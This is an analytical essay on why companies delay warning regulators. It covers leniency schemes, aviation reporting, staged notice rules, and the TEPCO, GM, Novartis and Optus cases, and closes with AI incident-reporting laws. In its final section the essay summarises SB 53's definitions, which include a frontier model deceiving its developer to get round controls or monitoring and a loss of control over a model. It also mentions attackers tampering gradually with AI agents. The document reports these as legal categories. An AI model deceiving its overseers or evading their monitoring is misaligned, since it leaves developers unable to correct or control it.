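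Suppose a bribe earns a company 30, and there is a 50% chance that investigators never get close to discovering it. If the company sees them getting close, it confesses in time, gives back the 30 and pays no fine. The company then gains 15 on average from the bribe and can't lose money on it. Without leniency, a company that was caught would have to give back the 30 and pay a fine of, say, 100, so it would lose 35 on average.

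The Department's conditions are designed to prevent this. A company that waits until an investigation is imminent is too late to qualify for leniency, and prosecutors can refuse it in aggravated cases. The policy also protects only companies, so the executive who paid the bribe can still go to prison. That threat should discourage bribery, but if the same executive helps decide whether the company discloses, it also gives them a strong personal reason to vote against disclosure.

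The objection is weaker for environmental violations when the company gives up the money it saved by breaking the rules and corrects the problem. The stronger criticism in those cases is that regulators may reward trivial disclosures too generously, especially if they also inspect less.

The objection is much weaker against leniency for companies that report a risk they know of but haven't quantified. A company that reports a valve it suspects is faulty may have broken no rule, and the regulator can waive penalties for an early or mistaken report without promising leniency for any fault in the valve itself. If the company had already hidden the defect for two years, the regulator could still punish it for that.

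### Protecting the person who reports

Aviation regulators rely more on protecting individuals. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

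The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees a danger can send it a confidential report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because people were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names and sends the reporter a slip as proof of filing.

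If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, the slip protects the pilot from a fine or licence suspension, though the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, criminal offences or cases that show the pilot isn't competent to fly.

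In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 makes many of these reports compulsory. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers, airport staff and others listed in the regulation must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. Anyone can report other hazards voluntarily.

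The regulation bars employers from penalising staff for reporting. It also bars states from bringing proceedings over unintended breaches that they know of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or cases where someone showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional care.

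This helps with the fear of retaliation that many employees in the silence studies described, which a lower corporate fine does not address. But it leaves the airline's own costs mostly unchanged.

NASA has received about two million reports since 1976. That is good evidence that people will use a confidential channel, but not that they report most of what happens. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about one runway could mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots are more conscientious about reporting.

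### A short notice first

A company can't fully report something it doesn't yet understand. *Two-stage reporting* therefore splits the duty into a short early notice and a fuller report later. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did this informally. In *Self Reports*, archived in 2012, it asked companies that found a violation to contact its staff without delay, before writing anything up. The staff could then advise on what to investigate, which might earn the company more credit and end the inquiry sooner.

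The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies this idea by setting a reporting timetable for operators of essential and important services, such as energy companies and hospitals.

| Time limit | What the organisation sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact |
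| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on the cause, the effects and the response |

If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report then and a final report later. An incident can count as significant because of the damage it could cause, so the organisation can report it before any damage occurs. Under the directive, notifying does not by itself increase the organisation's liability, and the authority should normally reply within 24 hours of the early warning.

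Under the same timetable, the boiler company would have written to the regulator on 15 April, the day after the head of product safety heard about the third valve. A few lines would have been enough to say that valves were sticking for an unknown reason. The regulator would have known ten weeks before the letter of 25 June, and the laboratory tests could have gone ahead unchanged.

An early notice is useful mainly because it does the firm little harm if the suspicion proves wrong. A firm that would otherwise investigate for a month first might therefore report at once. The notice could lose this advantage if the regulator publishes it immediately.

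Two-stage reporting still leaves room to argue about when the clock starts. Under NIS2, someone must first recognise an incident as significant, and a cautious lawyer can take a long time to decide whether it is. Regulators may also receive more early notices than they can read, as commenters to the EPA feared. A sensible system would let the regulator close most cases with a short acknowledgement and keep its staff for the serious ones.

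The second report also depends on evidence that the organisation kept while it was still unsure what had happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out a difficulty with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. EU law requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker can tamper with an agent gradually, and the attack may go unrecognised for longer than that. An early notice would give the organisation a reason to preserve those logs before they are deleted.

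## Four inquiries into delayed warnings

The dates on a form show how long a company took to report, but seldom why. Investigators who can read the company's emails and question its staff have a better chance of finding out. They have done this at a Japanese electricity company, an American carmaker, a Swiss drug maker and an Australian phone company. All four delayed telling an overseer something it would have wanted to know, and people at all four had been trying to understand the problem first.

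### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre tsunami

Four of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Their owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared them for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In July 2002 a Japanese government panel, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published an assessment that made 6 metres look too low. The panel concluded that a tsunami-producing earthquake of around magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

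In 2006 the nuclear regulator, NISA, told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's engineers thought they would have to account for the 2002 assessment, so they had a subsidiary work out what it implied. The subsidiary applied a model of an 1896 earthquake further north to the sea off Fukushima, and in March 2008 it calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the plant.

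On 10 June the engineers showed the figure to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. On 31 July he told them to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the industry used to assess tsunamis, whether plants should plan for such an earthquake. TEPCO would continue its recheck with the existing method until the society answered. One of the engineers later testified that the strength went out of him when he heard this.

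In 2009 TEPCO gave NISA a figure of nearly 9 metres, from a model of a tsunami in the year 869. It gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, according to the government committee that investigated the accident. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

Muto had a respectable case for waiting. The estimate was based on an earthquake that nobody had observed in that place, and he referred it to the body whose judgement the industry normally followed. Delay also seemed to carry little risk, even to someone who fully accepted the panel's figure. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or roughly 0.6% over a three-year study.

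Japanese courts largely accepted this argument in 2025. On 5 March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence causing death and injury. On 6 June the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. Both courts doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to make the executives expect a tsunami higher than the site. The panel had graded its confidence in the location and probability of such earthquakes as C, on a scale from A to D, and other official bodies had not adopted the assessment in their planning.

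But the judges in the criminal case asked only whether the assessment was solid enough to require a shutdown, because they treated a shutdown as the only step that would clearly have prevented the accident. That question is narrower than whether TEPCO should have told anyone. A company needs much less certainty to send its regulator a calculation with a note about its weaknesses. Under EPA's test for chemicals, which requires less evidence when the harm is severe, TEPCO would probably have had to report the 2008 estimate.

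The Tokyo District Court drew a similar distinction in the 2022 judgment. It accepted that consulting the engineering society was reasonable, but thought the executives should have made the buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight while they waited. That seems right as engineering, even though the High Court later held that they had no legal duty to do so.

It is less clear that an earlier report would have changed anything. NISA had known about the 2002 assessment since its publication and had not insisted that TEPCO use it. In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed both TEPCO and the regulators, who it said had given in to the industry. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected claims against the state by three votes to one, reasoning that a sea wall designed around the estimate would probably not have held back the actual tsunami,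 which was larger and came from more directions.

TEPCO also had reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to seismology. In October 2012 its own reform team admitted the company had feared that adopting stronger measures against severe accidents might lead local people to conclude that its plants were unsafe, and might force it to shut them until the work was finished. In the terms of the economic models, even a report that proved groundless would have been expensive for TEPCO. The team was describing the company's general attitude, so its admission doesn't prove what Muto was thinking in July 2008.

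### General Motors and the ignition switch

TEPCO had a number and doubted it. General Motors (GM) had dead drivers and couldn't explain them.

In 2002 GM started making cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could switch the engine off while the car was moving. The driver would then lose power steering and power-assisted brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

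GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall. They classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort, and they failed to connect it with the airbags. In a bulletin to dealers, GM suggested taking heavy items off the key ring. In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stiffer version but left the part number unchanged, so anyone who looked up the part would have thought the old and new cars had the same switch.

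Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, reconstructed what followed in a report to GM's board in May 2014. In early 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash suggested that the position of the switch had stopped the airbags from inflating. Around the same time, staff at the road safety agency, NHTSA, mentioned another fatal crash to GM, and a GM investigator started a list of similar cases. GM opened a formal investigation in 2011. Its investigators couldn't see why the failures were concentrated in older cars, since the part number hadn't changed. In May 2012 they tested switches at a scrapyard and found that many turned too easily.

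GM was still looking for the cause in April 2013, when lawyers for the family of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt identified it by showing that the switch had changed. Their expert had taken old and new switches apart and compared them. GM hired its own expert, who confirmed the change that autumn. A recall committee considered a recall on 17 December but asked for more information. It decided to issue one on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on 7 February.

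GM sent the notice exactly five working days after the committee's decision, so it met its deadline if the clock started at that decision. But in the agreement it signed with federal prosecutors in September 2015, GM admitted that some of its staff had known by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags and had been involved in deaths. Counting from then, the notice was about 20 months late.

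Prosecutors also said those 20 months passed because the staff in charge kept the matter out of the normal recall process until GM could fully explain the problem and say how it would deal with it. Meanwhile, GM representatives gave NHTSA presentations about how promptly the company handled safety defects.

Valukas was milder. He found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost, and concluded that the most senior executives learned of the defect only shortly before the recall. In his account, people passed the problem from committee to committee, and nobody took responsibility for it. Employees told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any.

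GM paid for the Valukas report, and Valukas's law firm had worked for the company before, which is a reason to read the report's conclusions about senior executives with some caution. Prosecutors had an interest in presenting the delay as a scheme. But the two accounts agree on most of the dates, and they can both be right. A company could fail to act on a problem for several years because nobody was responsible for fixing it, and then conceal it once a few people understood what it was.

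GM had good reason to delay the repair while it searched for a cause, because the replacement switches could have been faulty too. But it should still have reported the problem, since NHTSA accepts reports with numbers missing. An early notice could also have saved lives immediately, because drivers could have removed everything but the ignition key from their key rings, as GM told them to do in 2014. GM paid $900 million under the 2015 agreement. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, though it used a more generous standard of proof than a court would.

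### Novartis and the altered mouse data

The drug maker's delay was much shorter and, as far as anyone knows, injured no patients. The case is useful because the regulator was then making a decision that depended on the missing information.

AveXis, which the Swiss company Novartis bought in 2018, had developed a gene therapy called Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy. The disease weakens babies' muscles. Without treatment, children with the most severe form usually die or need permanent help with breathing before they are two. AveXis's application for FDA approval included tests on mice that compared the strength of different batches.

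On 14 March 2019 AveXis learned of an allegation that someone had manipulated some of the mouse data. It started an internal investigation but did not tell the FDA. The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May, 71 days later, and Novartis announced a price of about $2.1 million per patient. AveXis told the FDA about the data on 28 June, 106 days after it learned of the allegation.

The FDA made the matter public on 6 August. Peter Marks, who led the part of the agency responsible for gene therapies, said AveXis had known about the problem before the approval but reported it only afterwards. The agency still thought the treatment should stay on the market. The altered data were a small part of the application and did not come from the trials in children, which were the main evidence that the treatment worked. But Marks told reporters the FDA would probably have delayed the approval if it had known.

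Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, said the company had chosen to investigate before it went to the regulator, and denied that it had timed the report around the approval. Some investigation was sensible, because an allegation of fraud can come from a mistake or a grudge, and the company needed to find out which experiments it affected. A delayed approval might also have harmed babies who had few other options, although one other drug for the disease was already on sale.

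That last argument would have been a good one to put to the FDA. AveXis could have reported the allegation in March, explained that the human data were sound and asked the agency not to delay the treatment. By staying silent, it made a decision that belonged to the FDA. The company also had much to gain from a timely approval, so it was badly placed to judge whether the altered data justified a delay.

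The documents don't show whether Novartis waited because of the approval. Until 24 May, the record would have been the same whether the company was waiting for the approval or wanted a thorough investigation. The further 35 days fit a thorough investigation a little better, since a company waiting only for the approval could have reported the next morning. But such a company might equally have waited longer to make the connection less obvious.

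The FDA closed the matter in 2020 without a penalty. Novartis had by then promised to tell the agency about any credible allegation affecting data in a pending application within five working days of its quality department learning of it. This meant reporting at the start of an investigation rather than at the end. If Novartis had done this in March, the FDA would have had about two months to consider the problem before its decision.

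### Optus and the ten calls

Optus's delay lasted less than a day, and its timeline is detailed enough to separate the hours when the news had not reached the people who needed it from the hours when someone chose to wait.

At 12.17am on Thursday 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus and its contractor Nokia began to upgrade a firewall without first redirecting emergency traffic. Over the next 14 hours, hundreds of people in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. Ordinary calls mostly went through, so nothing looked badly wrong.

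Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* quotes an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. According to the review, Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to realise what had happened. Engineers had noticed failed calls within half an hour but did not identify them as emergency calls. At least five customers rang Optus's call centre in Manila to complain that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, and the staff there looked for faults in the callers' phones. Optus began to investigate properly only after the South Australian Ambulance Service rang at 1.15pm.

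The table shows what Optus knew from that afternoon on. It relies mainly on the timeline the company gave to a Senate inquiry, as reported in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*. ACMA is the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates phone companies.

| Time | What people at Optus knew | What Optus told ACMA or the government |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 2.34pm | Emergency calls were working again | Rang ACMA about the fault |
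| 2.52pm | About 10 calls might have failed | Emailed that figure to the communications department |
| 3.48pm | Nokia's records showed no failed calls | Nothing new |
| 7.50pm | 100 customers were affected | Nothing new |
| 8.43pm | One caller's household had reported a death, and another did so 15 minutes later | Nothing new |
| About midnight | More than 600 customers might be affected | Nothing new |
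| Friday, 12.25am | A call-centre manager emailed senior staff about two deaths, and nobody read it until morning | Nothing new |
| About 8am | The chief executive, Stephen Rue, heard about the deaths | Nothing new |
| 2.36pm | A third death had come to light | Rue rang the head of ACMA |

Almost 18 hours passed between the first report of a death and Rue's call to ACMA. The news took about 11 hours to reach Rue, the chief executive, who called ACMA nearly 7 hours later. Felicity Ross, who was in charge of public affairs, had learned on Thursday evening that at least 100 calls had failed. Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that she told senators she wished she had spoken to Rue then.

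#### The disused address

Optus's two emails to the department on Thursday afternoon went to an address the department no longer used for outage notices. Officials said the department had changed the address only seven days before, though it had warned phone companies weeks earlier (SBS News, *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*). One senator asked why the old address didn't send an automatic reply. The following Monday, an official asked the company to use the new address, and the Optus manager agreed to add it to the database. Optus (2025) later gave this exchange to the Senate.

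The department's first public account left this out, perhaps unintentionally. Chisholm, explaining in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* how Optus had kept the government uninformed, said on the department's behalf that Optus had notified it at 2.45pm on 18 September. Senators established only through questioning that the message had gone to the wrong place.

The mistake probably made little difference. An adviser to the communications minister received the same emails and didn't pass them on. The second email came seven minutes after the first and gave the impression that the problem was over, with about 10 calls affected and welfare checks under way. The department regularly gets notices of minor outages, and these emails would have looked like another one even if they had gone to the right address.

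Optus had similar trouble notifying Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the government. At about 2.20pm it texted Telstra that it had fixed the fault and that only around 10 calls seemed to be affected, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. But Optus's own timeline puts the last failed call at 2.31pm. A later email failed to reach Telstra at first because of a typing error, and it gave the wrong date for the repair.

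#### Accuracy first

Rue told the Senate inquiry that he had thought it "best to get the information accurately together" before he informed the regulator, the department and the minister's office. He also said it was important to have the facts (SBS News, *'What were you doing?'*). OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2026. Rue denied that Optus had misled anyone, saying its first figure was accurate as far as the company knew at the time.

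The later figures give him some support, because a company that had announced each one as fact would have had to withdraw several. Optus's estimate of how many customers could not get through went from 10 to 100, then to 624 and 631, before it settled on 455. The reports of deaths changed too. By 24 September, police had concluded that the outage was unlikely to have caused the death of a baby they had earlier counted, according to a situation report in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187 documents released*. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that by September 2026 Optus was linking two deaths to the outage and coroners were still investigating.

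Waiting also did not give Optus accurate figures to report. It took weeks to reach the figure of 455, so if Rue had really waited for accurate figures before telling ACMA, he would have rung in October or November. He rang on Friday afternoon with figures that turned out to be wrong, and he could have done so at eight that morning.

By then Rue was already sharing what he had. He rang the head of Singtel, Optus's parent company, at 8.52am, then texted his chairman at about 9am and three other directors from 10.28am. The information was incomplete but good enough to give them, and ACMA could have had the same facts, with the same warning that they might change.

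Optus had an even better opportunity to warn the department on Thursday afternoon. At 3.48pm, less than an hour after Optus had told the department about 10 calls, Nokia reported that it could find no failed calls. The calls had never reached the part of the network where call records were normally collected. Within 15 minutes the engineers had worked out another way to look for them. From then on, Optus knew that calls had failed and that its usual records couldn't show how many. It could have emailed the department again to say that the figure of 10 was unreliable and that a new count was under way.

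Optus had some reason to distrust a low first count. After a nationwide outage in November 2023, it told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed. Two months later it raised the number to at least 2,697, according to the Australian Senate's *The Optus network outage*. In both outages the first count missed most of the failed calls. Overseers should probably treat any figure given in the first hour of an outage as a minimum.

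#### What the law required

Rue said Optus had met its legal obligation, which he understood as declaring a significant outage. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, replied that she would have expected a company in that position to pass on important changes to its figures (The New Daily, *‘What on earth?’*). She also called the information "just too late" (iTnews, *Optus accused of low-effort, "inaccurate" outage notifications*).

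The rules in force that September required a phone company to notify the emergency call operator "as soon as possible" after becoming aware of a significant outage, and to send ACMA a copy by the next working day. A separate standard required it to give ACMA and the department information about major outages. On a narrow reading, the rules set a deadline only for the first notice, so a company could comply by sending an early notice that badly understated the problem and have no deadline for correcting it.

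In July 2026 ACMA (2026) took Optus's mobile company to the Federal Court. It alleged 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to Triple Zero and to carry their calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach. ACMA did not allege late notification, perhaps because it is hard to prove under rules with no fixed time limit, or because ACMA picked the breaches with the largest penalties.

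Other inquiries did criticise the delay. Schott blamed a "siloed working culture" and found that the network team had kept control of the incident overnight when it should have handed it to a central crisis team, which would have kept executives and outsiders informed. She also thought avoidable failures and cultural shortcomings had contributed to the incident, according to Vercoe's *Optus criticised for failures in fatal emergency call outage*. The Senate committee said in September 2026 that it was alarmed by her evidence of carelessness at Optus's network division. It also complained about the regulator, ACMA, citing its slow reporting, weak powers to gather information and lack of openness about its investigations, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*.

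Stricter rules took effect on 1 November 2025, six weeks after the outage. Phone companies must now report outages to ACMA and the emergency services in real time or face fines of up to A$30 million. Optus had opposed such a requirement in April, according to the news article *Months before triple zero failure, Optus claimed that giving live updates on outages would impose ‘huge burden’*. The objection had some merit, because engineers can't repair the network while they are writing updates. But on the Thursday evening the network was working again, and if one person's only job had been to keep ACMA informed, the welfare callers who heard about the deaths could have told that person.

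### What the four delays have in common

The lengths of the delays are very different, but the explanations are close to each other.

| Company | Awareness date | Overseer told | Delay | What the company was still trying to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | March 2008 | 7 March 2011 | About 3 years | Whether to plan for such an earthquake |
| GM | Spring 2012, as GM admitted | 7 February 2014 | About 20 months | Why only some cars failed |
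| Novartis | 14 March 2019 | 28 June 2019 | 106 days | How far the manipulation went |
| Optus | 8.43pm, 18 September 2025 | 2.36pm, 19 September 2025 | Almost 18 hours | How many calls had failed and who had been harmed |

In every case the company could have told its overseer and continued the same investigation. The civil engineers could have studied the Japan Trench, and GM could have taken switches apart, while a regulator knew about the question. An unfinished investigation is therefore a weak explanation for silence by itself. It does explain why people inside the company could feel comfortable with the silence, because they were busy with real work and an answer always seemed close.

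Each company also lacked a different piece of information. TEPCO knew how bad the harm could be but had doubts about its probability. GM knew that people had died but couldn't find the cause. Optus knew the cause by Thursday afternoon but couldn't count the victims. A form that required a probability, a cause and a number of people affected would have given each company a reason to wait, unless it allowed "unknown" as an answer in any box.

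At TEPCO and Novartis, people with the authority to report had the information and chose to study it further. At GM, according to Valukas, the people with authority mostly never heard about the problem. Optus had both problems: the information didn't reach people with authority during the night, and in the morning they chose to study it further. Making early reports less burdensome might have changed Muto's decision, but it wouldn't have got Optus's email opened before morning. Optus needed somebody on duty with permission to ring ACMA without asking an executive first. The experiments on silence and hierarchy suggest that formal permission might not be enough.

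The value of an earlier report also varied. It was probably highest at GM, where drivers could have protected themselves without spending anything. At Optus, the emergency calls had resumed by the time the first death was reported, so the later delay mainly meant that the government lost a day in which it could have helped to find callers and warn the public. At Fukushima, the value depends on whether NISA would have acted on the figure.

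### Hindsight

Readers of these timelines know how they end. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had turned out. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect on a case similar to TEPCO's in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and about three-quarters thought the risk too small to justify it. Others read the same evidence, learned that a flood had happened, and were asked whether the city had been negligent. More than half said it had. A warning about hindsight made no noticeable difference to their answers.

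The 15.7-metre estimate is especially prone to this, because the tsunami reached roughly that height at the plant, which makes the calculation look like a prediction. The subsidiary had modelled an earthquake of around magnitude 8 on one section of the trench. The real one was magnitude 9, released around ten times as much energy or more, and broke several sections at once. If the tsunami had been 8 metres high, the same calculation would now look exaggerated and Muto would look prudent.

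Judges and investigators can reduce the problem by relying on what people wrote at the time and looking at what others did with similar information. At the Tokai plant, further down the coast, Japan Atomic Power had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was not quite finished when the tsunami came in 2011, but it saved enough of the pumps to keep the reactor cool. The comparison isn't exact, because Tokai needed a much smaller wall, but it shows that an operator could act on an uncertain estimate without knowing that a tsunami would come.

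Hindsight affects some of the findings more than others. It can distort a judgement about whether the 2008 estimate was credible, but not when Optus's engineers counted 100 customers or the fact that AveXis heard the allegation before the FDA approved its drug.

### The warnings that came to nothing

The four inquiries are also a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, and nobody investigates why a company took three years to study a hazard that turned out not to exist.

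Suppose 1,000 companies each receive a worrying early sign, and 20 of them go on to have a disaster. Among both those 20 and the other 980, 60% wait for more information and 40% report at once. The disaster rate is then 2% both for companies that waited (12 of 600) and for those that reported at once (8 of 400), so waiting made no difference in this example. But inquiries into the 20 disasters will find that 12 companies had waited, and readers may conclude that waiting is dangerous because they won't hear about the 588 companies that waited and were fine.

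The example weakens the inquiries' case against waiting, but it doesn't justify waiting. If early reports would instead have prevented six of the 12 disasters, and a report costs 1 and a disaster 1,000, then 600 extra reports would cost 600 and save 6,000, even though 588 of them would be false alarms. If each report cost 20, they would cost 12,000, which is more than they would save. Four case studies can't provide any of these numbers. They show that sincere investigation and harmful delay can occur together, but not how often.

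The worst behaviour may also be missing from these inquiries, because they cover only delays that came to light. Novartis's delay became public because AveXis eventually reported itself, and GM's because a family's lawyer paid for an expert to take a switch apart. A company that waited, learned that its fears were justified and then kept quiet would not appear in any inquiry until something went wrong.

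An overseer could get a fairer sample by asking companies for a random selection of their closed internal investigations, including those that ended without a report. For each, it would need to know when an employee first raised the question, when the company answered it, and what the answer was. The sample would show how often a company that waited turned out to have nothing to report, the figure that both defenders and critics of waiting need.

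## What AI developers must report, and to whom

Drug companies and carmakers have had to follow reporting rules for decades, but the rules for AI developers are new. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026.

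### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every *frontier developer* to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer, whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has extra duties.

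Developers must report any *critical safety incident*, which can take four forms:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
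4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

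The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to critical safety incidents, so a model that has escaped and could soon kill someone, but has not yet hurt anyone, may not trigger it unless the model has also deceived its developer.

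The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. The developer doesn't have to give a probability or a number of victims, but it can't explain why an incident qualifies until it has decided that it does. The act doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it finished analysing the event. The reporting period would then start when the developer made its determination, as it does for carmakers.

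Cal OES invites confidential reports from developers and members of the public on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office may pass them to other parts of government. A mistaken report should therefore do a developer fairly little harm. In the example of the month's inquiry, the harm from a mistaken report affected the firm's decision more than a penalty for lateness did. The office must also publish anonymised totals every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

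Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A summary might mention a near miss that falls below the threshold for an incident report, but the act doesn't require it to.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no civil penalty under the act if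 it doesn't.

SB 53 protects some employees who report risks themselves. A developer may not silence or punish a *covered employee* for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this definition leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and temps.

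The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list of protected recipients. An employee who used its portal would have to rely on an older labour law that protects people who report suspected legal violations to government agencies. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. The updates might encourage reports from employees who would otherwise stay silent because they expect nothing to change.

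### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act covers similar developers. KPMG (2026) compares the two state laws and lists the same three kinds of model behaviour under catastrophic risk for both. New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

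When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said the 72 hours ran from when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Under the bill the legislature had passed that June, they ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned facts sufficient to reasonably believe one had occurred. In the boiler company's case, those two starting points were more than two months apart.

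Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

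"Without undue delay" is vague, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 puts numbers on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
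- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. If it lacks some of the required information, it notes that in the report. Under those rules, Optus or GM could have filed a report before it had a final count or knew the cause.

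| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What counts as an incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer |
| RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred, as Hochul described it | 72 hours | Apparently close to SB 53 | Apparently as in SB 53 |
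| EU AI Act | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, though a serious breach is enough |

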